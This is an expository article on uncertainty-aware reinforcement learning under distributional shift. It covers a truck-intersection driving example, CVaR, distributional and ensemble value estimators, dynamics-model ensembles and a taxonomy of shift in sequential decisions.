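# The robustness of uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning under distributional shift, and how to test it before deployment

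## Reinforcement learning, and policies that act on their own uncertainty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions. The program, or *agent*, acts on an *environment*, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score over time. Researchers have applied the method to board games, robots, driving and power grids. Most of these agents learn which action looks best but not how reliable that judgement is. An *uncertainty-aware* agent also estimates its own uncertainty and uses the estimate to choose actions or to ask for help. Researchers hope that such an agent will behave sensibly under *distributional shift*, when conditions differ from those that generated its training experience.

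### A truck at an intersection

A driving simulation in *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The agent is trained to drive a 12-metre truck across an intersection, where it must yield to crossing cars, some of them hidden behind obstacles. The *state* is the position, speed and heading of every vehicle at one moment. The *observation* is the part of the state the agent can see, which excludes hidden cars. Once per simulated second, the agent chooses one of three *actions*: stop, cruise or go. The simulator then advances by one second. This step is a *transition*, and the environment's transition function gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. The agent has no access to the function itself, only to its results. The *reward* is 10 for getting across, −10 for a collision, −10 for coming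 too close to another vehicle, and 0 otherwise. An *episode* ends when the truck crosses or collides, or after 100 steps.

A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

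The truck experiments used a discount factor of γ = 0.95. Crossing after 16 seconds is then worth about 10 × 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 4.4, crossing after 24 seconds about 2.9, and a collision after 16 seconds about −4.4. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets the discount factor as assuming that the interaction ends at the next step with probability 1 − γ, which would be 5% for the truck.

The *value function* gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows a given policy. The action-value function, or Q-function, gives the expected return from taking a particular action in that state and following the policy afterwards. Many agents learn a Q-function and take the action with the highest Q-value. The training target for each step is the reward just received plus the discounted Q-value of the next step, so the agent learns partly from its own earlier estimates. This practice is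 called bootstrapping, and it passes an error in the value of one state into the values of the states that lead to it. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) lists bootstrapping among the features that make accurate uncertainty estimates hard to get in reinforcement learning.

### Where the experience comes from

In *online* training, the agent repeatedly collects experience with its current policy and uses it to update the policy. In *offline* training, it learns from a fixed dataset that some other policy collected, perhaps that of human operators or an older controller, and doesn't interact with the environment until training is over. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the reason for working offline is that collecting data online can be expensive or dangerous, as in robotics, healthcare and driving. An online agent that overrates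 an action will try it and discover the error, but an offline agent can't try the action during training, so the error can grow as training goes on.

Many robotics and driving projects train a policy online in a simulator and then transfer it to a real machine. Deployment is the phase in which the policy's actions have real consequences, and a simulator is only a guess at deployment conditions. *Nominal conditions* are the unshifted conditions under which the policy trained. Hoel and colleagues trained each agent for three million steps and then tested it on 1,000 new episodes from the same simulator with the same settings, so their basic test is nominal. They also tested the agents in faster traffic, where the uncertainty estimates start to matter.

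### Chance and ignorance

An agent's uncertainty can be *aleatoric*, which comes from chance in the environment, or *epistemic*, which comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but does not remove aleatoric uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to the distinction.

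The truck can face either kind of uncertainty. As it approaches the blind corner, the agent's aleatoric uncertainty is large because it cannot see whether a car is coming, but its epistemic uncertainty is small because it has plenty of experience of this corner from millions of training steps. To create the opposite case, Hoel and colleagues raised the top speed of the crossing cars from the 15 metres per second used in training to as much as 25. They also started the truck close to the intersection, with a clear view, to exclude the effects of chance. The agent's epistemic uncertainty should then be large, because it has never encountered a car that fast.

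The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the choice of inputs. Lockwood and Si (2022), in *A Review of Uncertainty for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat the division as a heuristic that depends on context, since adding an input variable can make apparent noise disappear. For example, a camera mounted at the corner would let the agent observe the hidden car, so uncertainty about the car is irreducible only given the agent's current observations. The meaning of "epistemic" also varies. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares the habits of physicists and machine-learning researchers, notes that the latter usually mean uncertainty about a model's parameters after training. This definition doesn't cover every kind of ignorance, because an agent can have little uncertainty about its parameters and still be wrong if its inputs omit something important.

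### Conditional value-at-risk

An agent that maximises expected return treats a rare disaster as one more term in an average. The usual alternative is *conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, the average outcome in the worst given fraction of cases. For a random return Z and a fraction α, *Return Capping* (2025) defines it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_x(Z)\,dx,$$

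where VaRₓ(Z), the value-at-risk, is the smallest number z for which the probability of a return of z or less is at least x.

Suppose a policy has five equally likely returns of −10, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The mean is 2. The worst fifth of cases contains only the −10, so CVaR at α = 0.2 is −10. The worst two fifths contain −10 and 2, so CVaR at α = 0.4 is −4. At α = 0.3, the worst cases are all of the −10 and half of the 2, which gives (0.2 × −10 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.3 = −6. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean. A second policy that always returns 1 has a lower mean, but its CVaR is 1 at every α. An agent that maximises the mean therefore picks the first policy, while an agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.4 picks the second.

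Papers that use losses instead of returns often define α the opposite way. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026), CVaR at level α is the expected loss within the worst 1 − α of cases, so α = 0.95 there is as severe as α = 0.05 here.

### Four uses of an estimate

During training, an agent can use its uncertainty to decide what to try next. Hoel and colleagues did this with an *ensemble* of ten networks trained on different samples of the agent's experience. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one network at random and takes the actions that network rates highest until the episode ends. The agent therefore tries only actions that at least one network rates highly.

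An uncertainty estimate used to guide exploration has to separate ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) from chance (aleatoric uncertainty). Lockwood and Si point out that an agent drawn to any kind of uncertainty will keep returning to places where there is only noise to find. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) formally requires that, other things equal, exploring by epistemic uncertainty should take fewer samples than exploring by aleatoric uncertainty. It also requires the epistemic estimate to shrink as the agent trains longer in the same environment. The exact size of the estimate matters less. If it is too high somewhere, the agent wastes a few episodes there, but those episodes supply the data that correct it. An estimate that is too low is a more lasting mistake, because the agent may never go there.

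In offline training, the agent uses the uncertainty estimate to avoid poorly known actions rather than seek them out. Levine and colleagues describe the general method, which scores each action by its average Q-value minus a multiple of its uncertainty. If one action has an estimated value of 5 with a spread of 1, and another has 7 with a spread of 4, subtracting one spread leaves 4 and 3, so the agent chooses the first. Without this penalty, choosing the highest Q-value tends to select actions whose values are overestimated. If the network wrongly gives a large value to an action that the dataset never contains, the policy learns to take that action and gets no further experience that could correct the error. *SHAPO* (2026) applies similar pessimism to exploration, where safety is a concern in regions with little data.

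For this use, the uncertainty must be large wherever the value estimate is wrong, and roughly the right size on the scale of the reward. Levine and colleagues consider this much more demanding than exploration, where the agent only needs good behaviour to be among the possibilities it considers. Penalties that are too large keep the policy from improving, while ones that are too small let it exploit the errors. In 2020 they judged that methods which keep the policy close to the data, or which lower the Q-values directly, were outperforming methods based purely on uncertainty. That judgement looks dated, because in 2022 Lockwood and Si reported that an ensemble method had achieved the best offline results of its time, although it sometimes needed up to 500 Q-functions. Good benchmark scores are still only indirect evidence about the uncertainty estimates, and Lockwood and Si call for measurements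 of how close such estimates come to the true values.

A policy that weighs bad outcomes more heavily is mainly using aleatoric uncertainty. In sparse traffic, Hoel and colleagues trained one agent on the mean return and another on CVaR at α = 0.5. The mean-return agent drove through at full speed whenever it saw no car. It collided in 10.8% of test episodes and took 15.8 seconds on average to cross. The CVaR agent slowed down at the blind corner, collided in 0.1% of episodes, and took 24.0 seconds on average.

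Rough arithmetic with the returns worked out earlier explains both policies, assuming that every episode lasts the average time and ignoring near misses. Speeding yields 4.4 in about 89% of cases and −4.4 in the rest, a mean of about 3.5. Slowing down yields about 2.9, so speeding has the higher mean. But collisions make up more than a fifth of the worst half of the fast episodes, which brings the average of that half down to about 2.5, below the return from slowing down. In an example with a hidden car approaching, both agents' networks assigned a small probability to a negative return, but the fast agent's objective gave that probability little weight.

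CVaR depends on an accurate estimate of the lower tail of the return distribution, where data are scarcest. At α = 0.01, only one episode in a hundred falls in the tail, so *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* extrapolates from less extreme losses. The distribution must also describe the returns of the policy that will act. Hoel and colleagues warn against training on the mean and lowering α afterwards, because the agent then guards against risks that its new policy would never face. The tail also reflects how often events occurred in training. If cars began to arrive five times as often, a distribution learned in sparse traffic would understate the danger, and a small α would not necessarily compensate.

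The remaining use is to stop, or to hand control to a *fallback*, a simpler controller or a person, when uncertainty passes a threshold. This has become a common design:

- Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, switches a power network from the learned policy to a slower conventional optimiser. During training the same epistemic estimate encourages exploration, so it first draws the agent towards unfamiliar conditions and later takes control away from it there.
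- *SEVI* (2026) switches a physical robot to a recovery policy, trained on human demonstrations that start from near-failure states, when either predicted risk or epistemic uncertainty is too high.
- *PROOF* (2026) has a legged robot fall back to walking without vision when its camera input looks unreliable.

Here the estimate must fall on the correct side of a fixed threshold in time for the fallback to work, even in conditions that training may never have included. The truck's fallback commands a stop only if the truck can still brake before the intersection. Otherwise the truck takes whatever action the agent recommends, so a late alarm has no effect. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) assumes a stronger fallback, a controller that reaches the goal by itself, even if inefficiently. Handing over control can also slow the truck down. In dense traffic, the strictest threshold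 on aleatoric uncertainty eliminated collisions for one of the truck agents but increased its average crossing time from 33.0 to 61.2 seconds.

### An estimate learned from the same experience

All four uses depend on an uncertainty estimate that a network learned to compute from the same training experience that shaped the policy. When conditions shift, the policy and the estimate can therefore go wrong together, and the agent may take a bad action while its estimated uncertainty is low.

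Charpentier and colleagues note that two popular uncertainty estimators, ensembles and a method that randomly switches off parts of a network, come with no guarantee of meaningful output on extreme inputs, and that policies built from standard networks are provably overconfident there. *PROOF* has a narrower version of this problem. Its network learns to predict the error in its own reading of the camera image, including under the image corruption seen in training, but the training objective does not force the predicted error to rise for a new kind of fault. *SEVI* is limited in a similar way because it sets its thresholds on held-out data, which helps only to the extent that deployment resembles that data.

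The estimates do sometimes work. *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2018) trained five networks to push a cube with a robotic arm. For a goal position absent from training, the spread of estimated values was broad for every action, as it should be. In the truck experiment, a strict threshold on disagreement between the ensemble's networks reduced collisions with speeding cars almost to zero, though more episodes ran out of time.

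That success depended on the number of networks and the strength of a fixed random component that keeps their outputs different on unfamiliar inputs. When either was too small, the agent was worse at recognising the fast cars as unfamiliar. Under nominal conditions, these settings made little difference. Agents with 3, 10 and 30 networks collided in 3.0%, 1.5% and 1.9% of episodes, and Hoel and colleagues describe the effect as low. A developer tuning the agent only on nominal tests would have had little reason to choose the settings that worked when the traffic sped up.

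## How agents estimate their uncertainty

The truck agent estimated its uncertainty with an ensemble of value functions with fixed random components, and the ensemble's settings decided whether the agent recognised fast cars. Other agents learn a full distribution of returns, a model of the environment's next state, or a single network whose errors reveal unfamiliar inputs. These estimators compute different quantities and are trained on different targets. The target determines whether a large estimate reflects chance, the agent's ignorance or just noise from training.

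### Learning a distribution of returns

An ordinary Q-network outputs one number per action, the expected return. A *distributional* value function outputs a probability distribution over returns. It learns from an equation that Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, turned into a practical algorithm:

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R(s,a) + \gamma Z(S',A')$$

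Here Z(s, a) is the random return from taking action a in state s, and the D means the two sides have the same distribution. The randomness on the right comes from the reward R, the next state S′ and action A′, and the return that follows them. Averaging both sides gives the ordinary relation between Q-values.

C51, the algorithm of Bellemare and colleagues, describes a distribution with a finite set of 51 possible returns, called atoms, spaced equally from −10 to 10. The network outputs a probability for each atom. Suppose the reward is 1 and γ is 0.95. An atom at 2 in the next state's distribution moves to 1 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.9. No atom sits at 2.9, so C51 gives three quarters of the probability to the atom at 2.8 and one quarter to the atom at 3.2. After doing this for every atom, C51 trains the network to match the resulting distribution by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure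 of mismatch between distributions.

QR-DQN, from Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, fixes the probabilities and moves the returns. The network outputs N equally likely returns, each an estimate of a *quantile*. The quantile at level τ is the value that the return falls below with probability τ. For an estimate θ and a target z, the loss is

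$$\rho_\tau(z-\theta) = (z-\theta)\,(\tau - \mathbf{1}[z<\theta]),$$

where the last term is 1 if z is below θ and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.1, a target above the estimate pulls it up with weight 0.1, and a target below pulls it down with weight 0.9. The pulls balance when a tenth of the targets lie below the estimate. With N = 5, the levels are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so a perfect network would output −10, 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the five-outcome policy used earlier to explain CVaR. Averaging the lowest two gives the CVaR at α = 0.4, which is −4. QR-DQN needs no advance guess about the range of returns. On Atari 2600 games, with scores measured as a percentage of a human baseline, its median was 33 percentage points above C51's 178%.

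*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduced the third algorithm, IQN, which takes τ as an input. Training draws τ at random, so one network learns the return at every quantile. The size of the network and the amount of training, rather than the number of outputs, then limit its accuracy. To act on CVaR, the agent draws τ only from between 0 and α and averages the resulting return estimates.

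All three algorithms aim to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) uses a coin to explain how this differs from epistemic uncertainty. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, a distributional estimate after equal numbers of each has a standard deviation of 0.5, whether the data contain two flips or two thousand. Epistemic uncertainty about the coin's probability of heads shrinks as data arrive. Starting from a uniform prior, the belief about that probability has a standard deviation of about 0.22 after two flips and 0.011 after two thousand.

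### How bootstrapping adds spread

The distributional algorithms all use bootstrapping, which means they "learn a guess from a guess", a textbook phrase that Bellemare and colleagues borrow. Anything that widens the estimated distribution at one state carries over into the targets for earlier states, where the added spread looks the same as randomness in the environment.

C51's rounding step can add variance to the estimated return distribution even when the return is certain. For example, splitting a return of 2.9 between the grid values 2.8 and 3.2 preserves the mean but adds a variance of 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The next update multiplies that variance by γ², where γ is the discount factor, and rounding then adds more. If every update added 0.03 and γ were 0.95, the variance would level off at 0.03 / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.31, a standard deviation of about 0.55 in a deterministic environment.

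The Atari games in the C51 experiments were deterministic, so Bellemare and colleagues were surprised that the learned distributions often looked close to Gaussian instead of concentrating on one or two values. They attribute this shape to discounting combined with fixed atoms.

A changing policy also adds spread to the predicted returns. Suppose the next state offers one action with a return of exactly 0 and another with a return of either 1.01 or −0.99, equally likely. The means are 0 and 0.01, so a tiny estimation error can change which action the agent prefers. Each change switches the previous state's target between a single point and two points that are 2 apart. A network that trains on both targets learns a mixture that matches neither action's returns. Bellemare and colleagues use a similar example to show that the distribution may never converge if the agent always chooses the action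 with the highest estimated mean, even though the mean itself converges. For a fixed policy, the distribution converges too.

Some of the learned spread reflects real uncertainty about the return. In Pong, the exact timing of the reward depends on game memory that the agent can't observe, and C51 learned a distribution with two peaks. Telling real spread from false requires comparing the learned distribution with actual returns. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) makes that comparison and traces the false spread to bootstrapped targets from a changing policy, the rounding step and optimisation noise.

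### Ensembles of value functions

An ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement between several value functions. Lockwood and Si describe an early version, bootstrapped DQN, whose members are ten output heads that share the lower layers of one network. "Bootstrapped" here refers to resampling the data, rather than to updating value estimates from other value estimates. Osband and colleagues give each transition a 50% chance of entering each member's training data. The uncertainty of an action is the variance of the members' Q-values for it. This variance should fall as data accumulate.

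Each ensemble member has to learn from its own estimate of the next state's value. Suppose state A always leads to state B without reward, and three members assign B values of 9, 10 and 11. At γ = 0.95, their own targets for A are 8.55, 9.5 and 10.45, so the disagreement about B carries over to A. If all three learned from the average, each would get a target of 9.5, and the ensemble would show no uncertainty about A despite its uncertainty about B. Osband and colleagues prove that a common way of training Bayesian value networks passes no uncertainty from B to A.

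Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network to estimate uncertainty. It runs the same input several times, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time, and takes the variance of the outputs. But Osband and colleagues prove that if the dropout rate is fixed, duplicating the whole dataset doesn't change the resulting distribution, so the agent can't distinguish one observation from a thousand identical ones.

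Resampling can also fail to make the members disagree about states the agent has never visited. If every reward so far was zero, every resampled dataset contains only zero rewards, and all the members may predict zero everywhere. Osband and colleagues address this with *randomised priors*. They add a second network $p_k$, with fixed random weights, to each trainable network $f_k$ and use the sum as the Q-function. Training adjusts $f_k$ until the sum fits the data, so $f_k$ learns to compensate for $p_k$ where there are data. Elsewhere, the members can still disagree because each has a different $p_k$.

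For linear models with Gaussian noise, this procedure produces exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over models given the data. There is no such result for neural networks. How much the members disagree far from the data depends on the random networks and on how $f_k$ generalises. This may be why the strength of the prior mattered so much for the truck.

### Separating chance from ignorance

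An ensemble whose members each predict a distribution can estimate both kinds of uncertainty. If member k predicts a mean μₖ and a variance σₖ², and K members have equal weight, the total variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}},$$

where μ̄ is the average of the means. Take five members with means 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, each with a standard deviation of 3. The mean of their variances is 9. The variance of their means is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 5 = 0.4. The total is 9.4, of which about 4% is epistemic. More data would barely narrow this forecast, so an exploring agent should look elsewhere. A fallback that responds to the total would fire mostly because of chance.

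The formula doesn't count members' disagreement about spread, and so about risk, as epistemic. Suppose two members both predict a mean of 10, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with 5. The aleatoric part is (1 + 25) / 2 = 13 and the epistemic part is 0. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* describes an alternative for quantile networks. It averages the members' quantiles and takes the variance of the resulting distribution as aleatoric, then counts the members' disagreement at each quantile as epistemic. The total is still 13, but if the two distributions have the same shape, it splits into 9 aleatoric and 4 epistemic. For the five members above, the two methods give the same split.

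Neither method detects an error that all the members share. If every member predicts a mean of 10 and the true mean is 4, the disagreement is zero. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* therefore adds the squared distance between the ensemble's average and the training target to its epistemic estimate. The added term helps the agent choose which stored experience to learn from, but the agent cannot compute it before acting, because the target includes the reward and next state that follow the action.

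### Single-network estimators

Training ten networks takes roughly ten times as much computation as training one, unless they share layers. *Random network distillation*, an older method, trains only one network, a predictor that learns to reproduce the output of a fixed random network on the inputs the agent has encountered. The predictor's remaining error tends to be large on unfamiliar inputs. But this error reflects only the novelty of the current input, so a familiar state gets a low score even if the policy is about to take the agent to an unfamiliar one.

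Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, extend the method to later steps. They use a fixed random network g to generate an artificial reward,

$$r_g = g(s,a) - \gamma\, g(s',a'),$$

and train a second network u by bootstrapping to predict the return from it. The correct answer is known in advance. When the artificial rewards are discounted and added up, each later value of g cancels, which leaves g(s, a). The squared difference between u and g is the uncertainty estimate. It disappears only if the data cover what the policy will go on to do.

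Zanger and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of states. The data contain only action *a*, but the policy under evaluation takes action *b* in the third state, where u has not been trained on it. If the error there is 1 and γ is 0.7, bootstrapping passes an error of 0.7 to the second state and 0.49 to the first. The estimate in the first state therefore reflects the unknown action two steps ahead.

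For infinitely wide networks, these squared errors provably match the variance of an ensemble of value functions. With ordinary networks, the method performed as well as large ensembles on grid-world tasks that required the agent to decline goals it could not reach.

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ensemble with a network that takes an index as an extra input, so that each index gives a different plausible value function. In a regression test meant to examine why such estimators are unreliable, both a ten-member ensemble and an indexed network with an ordinary random prior gave low uncertainty in the gaps between clusters of data. With a prior built from random cosine waves, uncertainty kept growing with distance from the data. The designer sets how quickly the waves vary, and so assumes how far apart two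 inputs must be before the output at one is little help in predicting the output at the other.

Randomised priors also disturb bootstrapping. Because the fixed network appears in both the estimate and its target, the trainable part effectively learns from a reward of r + γg(s′, a′) − g(s, a), omitting the index. This is the task reward minus the artificial reward of Zanger and colleagues. Their method learns from the artificial reward separately, but randomised priors mix it into the task reward, where it acts as noise that bootstrapping spreads.

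The remedy of Diaz-Bone and colleagues, part of an algorithm called DEVOTE, is to give each job its own trainable part:

- One part learns the mean value from the task reward alone.
- Another learns to cancel the prior on visited states.
- A third carries what is left of the prior back from future states.

In a test on a simulated cart that swings up a pole, the separation made the uncertainty better at identifying states that the policy rarely visits and strengthened the correlation between uncertainty and value error. Those states came from the same simulator, so the test does not cover changed physics. For exploration, DEVOTE propagates the absolute size of the leftover prior, so the result is a bonus for reachable novelty and no longer a spread of plausible values.

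### Ensembles of dynamics models

A *dynamics model* is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. An agent with such a model can simulate the consequences of its actions before choosing one. The training target is the observed next state, so bootstrapping doesn't distort the predicted spread.

The standard design comes from Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, whose algorithm is called PETS. Each of its five networks outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for the next state. In one dimension, the loss is

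$$\frac{(\mu - s')^2}{\sigma^2} + \log \sigma^2 .$$

Each network predicts a mean and a variance, and its training loss is the squared error divided by the variance, plus the logarithm of the variance. A larger variance reduces the first term but increases the second. If the average squared error is 4, a variance of 1 gives a loss of 4, a variance of 16 gives about 3.0, and the correct variance of 4 gives about 2.4. The output variance captures randomness that differs from state to state, and disagreement between the networks, each trained on resampled data, captures epistemic uncertainty. Chua and colleagues warn that the output variance takes arbitrary values on out-of-distribution inputs, since no data constrain it there.

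PETS plans by simulating many copies of the current state, called particles, under candidate action sequences. In one variant, each particle switches randomly between networks at every step, and in another it keeps the same network throughout. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again.

Whether each particle switches networks at every step or keeps the same one can matter a great deal over long horizons. Suppose five networks predict mean movements of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 per step, each with a standard deviation of 3. With switching, the variance after 100 steps is 100 × (9 + 0.4) = 940. Without switching, chance still contributes 900, but the constant differences between the networks contribute 100² × 0.4 = 4,000, so epistemic uncertainty grows from 4% of the variance after one step to 82% after 100. Keeping the same network also lets the agent separate the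 two kinds of uncertainty by comparing the variance within each network's particles with the variance between networks.

On a simulated running task, PETS needed an eighth as many samples as Soft Actor-Critic and 1/125 as many as Proximal Policy Optimization, two leading model-free algorithms.

### Model exploitation

A planner searches for the actions with the highest predicted return, and some actions look good only because the model is wrong about them. Choosing such actions is called *model exploitation*. Suppose 100 plans all have a true return of 5, and the model's predictions have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking plan will have a predicted return of about 7.5 on average, but it will still yield 5. With only ten plans, the average prediction for the best-looking plan would be about 6.5, so comparing more plans increases the overestimate. The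 problem is worse when the plans also differ in true return, because the planner may pass over a good plan for a bad one with a favourable error.

*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) formalises the problem as a limit C on how far the real return can fall below the model's prediction. C grows with the number of simulated steps and with the model's worst error in the region where the agent uses it. Short simulations keep C small but can make the agent short-sighted. Other methods instead try to keep the agent where the model is accurate, using epistemic uncertainty as a stand-in for the true error, which is unknown.

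*MOPO* (2020), a method for offline training, subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u is the model's estimated uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *MOPO* proves that if u is at least as large as the model's real error, the learned policy will do nearly as well as the best policy that stays where u is small. In practice u is usually the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts, which may be smaller than the real error.

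λ also has to be tuned. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) trained a walking policy for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, from a fixed dataset. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policy exploited the model's errors to collect high imagined rewards. At λ = 1.0, the imagined rewards rose steadily and agreed well with performance under the real dynamics. Too much caution also hurts performance. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the dataset contains it.

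Instead of applying a penalty, Frauenknecht and colleagues stop any simulated run that leaves a "certain area", the states and actions where epistemic uncertainty is below a threshold. This doesn't catch small errors that add up inside the area, so their Infoprop method also tracks accumulated error. It treats the ensemble members as noisy measurements of one true distribution and combines them. For the five predictions above, the combined forecast has a mean of 10 and a variance of 9, and the method records the disagreement of 0.4 separately. The run ends when the information lost to such disagreement passes a second threshold.

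The method used 11 minutes of real-world data to train a small unicycle robot, the Mini Wheelbot, to race, and the policy substantially outperformed a conventional planning controller. In a related method for safe exploration, a second policy replaces any action that would lead to failure or out of the certain area. This method reduced failures by two orders of magnitude compared with methods that only limit the expected number of failures, though it offers no strict guarantee. In both cases, the agent kept collecting data on the system it controlled, so the certain area could grow.

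A frozen model has no such correction. If a motor weakens after training, the robot's states and commands can stay inside the certain area while all the ensemble members agree on an outdated prediction. Each estimator therefore depends on some assumption about later conditions:

| Estimator | What it measures | Cost | What it assumes about later conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| C51, QR-DQN, IQN | Chance in the return, plus training noise | One network; C51 trained at about 75% of the speed of an ordinary Q-network | Chance events are as frequent as in training |
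| Value ensemble with randomised priors | Disagreement about expected return | Several networks or heads, often ten | Changes produce inputs on which the members disagree |
| Ensemble of distributional networks | Chance and disagreement, separately | Several networks with larger outputs | Both of the assumptions above |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Sensitivity of the output to switching off parts of the network | One network, run several times per input | This sensitivity rises on unfamiliar inputs |
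| Random network distillation | Novelty of the current input | One trained and one fixed network | Changes are visible in the current input |
| Universal value-function uncertainties | Gaps in the data along the policy's future path | One trained and one fixed network | Familiar actions still lead to the same next states |
| DEVOTE | Novelty that the policy can reach | Three trained value components, a fixed prior and two policies | Distance between inputs reflects how much the agent knows |
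| Ensemble of dynamics models | Chance and disagreement about the next state | Typically five networks, plus simulation | Familiar actions still have the same effects |

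## What distributional shift means when decisions follow one another

The uncertainty estimators described so far each assume something about later conditions, such as that familiar actions keep their familiar effects. To find out which assumption has failed, we need a definition of shift that identifies what changed. In ordinary machine learning, shift means that the joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs differs between training and use. A reinforcement learning agent partly determines its own inputs, because its actions affect what it observes next. Researchers have therefore used "shift" to mean several different things.

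### Five places where a change can start

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a single step of interaction, with state s, observation o, action a, next state s′ and reward r. The probability of the whole step is a product of five factors:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

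This form assumes that the observation affects the next state and the reward only through the action. A *distributional shift* is a change in this joint distribution while the policy's learned parameters stay fixed. Without that condition, ordinary learning would count as shift, because the distribution changes as the policy improves, even in a constant environment.

Consider a robot arm that picks metal parts out of a bin and packs them. A change could start in any of the five factors:

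| Component | Factor | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | p(s) at the start of an episode | A new supplier stacks the parts on their sides |
| Observation | p(o \| s) | Someone knocks the camera out of position |
| Policy implementation | p(a \| s, o), same parameters | An engineer rounds the network's numbers so that it runs on a cheaper chip |
| Transition | p(s′ \| s, a) | The gripper pads wear smooth, so the same grip lets parts slip |
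| Reward | p(r \| s, a, s′) | The customer starts charging for scratched parts |

After the first step of an episode, each state results from the previous transition. If worn pads drop parts and leave the bin in a mess, the shift is in the transition factor, and the messy bin is a consequence. A reward change does not affect what a frozen policy does, so the arm packs exactly as before, but its work is worth less.

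The label also depends on what the designer includes in the state. Wibowo and colleagues classify a new background colour as an initial-state change, a moving light as a transition change and a moved camera as an observation change, although all three alter the image the agent receives. Faster cars in the truck simulation would be an initial-state change if they were present at the start of the episode, and a transition change if the simulator added them later. Wibowo and colleagues found no tests of observation or policy-implementation changes in the eleven published experiments they classified, partly because they counted new scenery as an initial-state change.

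### When the change happens

Wibowo and colleagues distinguish three *regimes* by when a component changes. In the out-of-distribution regime, it changes between training and deployment, as when the arm trains in a simulator with too much friction. In the non-stationary regime, it changes during operation, as when the pads wear down over several months. In the combined regime, it changes at both times, as when the arm trains with too much friction and its pads then wear down in use.

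In the experiments that Wibowo and colleagues class as non-stationary, the agent continues to learn after the change. A frozen policy can face the same wear but cannot adapt, so a good result for a learning agent is weak evidence of how a frozen one will perform. They argue that anyone claiming robustness should specify both the component and the regime, since the ranking of algorithms in their experiments depended on which component changed.

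### Moving obstacles and a mirrored camera

Suppose the obstacles in a grid move one cell at every step under a fixed rule. The agent's observations keep changing, but Wibowo and colleagues do not count this as a shift, because the rule that generates the observations stays the same. If the obstacles start to move at random, or two cells at a time, there is a shift because the transition factor has changed.

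Whether wear on the gripper pads counts as a shift depends on the choice of state. If the state includes pad thickness and the pads wear at a fixed rate, there is no shift, as with the moving obstacles. If the state omits thickness, there is a shift, because the same grip in the same recorded state has a different result in June than in January. A policy that never trained with thin pads may fail either way.

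A mirrored camera can cause the opposite problem, a shift that doesn't show in the observations. Before the change, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Afterward, the agent starts on the left with probability 0.3, but the camera swaps left and right, so it still shows the agent on the left with probability 0.7.

| True side and image | Before | After |
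|---|---|---|
| On the left, image shows left | 0.7 | 0 |
| On the right, image shows right | 0.3 | 0 |
| On the right, image shows left | 0 | 0.7 |
| On the left, image shows right | 0 | 0.3 |

The image shows left 70% of the time both before and after the change, so the agent can't detect the change from first observations, however many episodes it collects. An uncertainty estimate computed from those observations alone can't detect it either. The change can become apparent once the agent moves, because its movements look mirrored.

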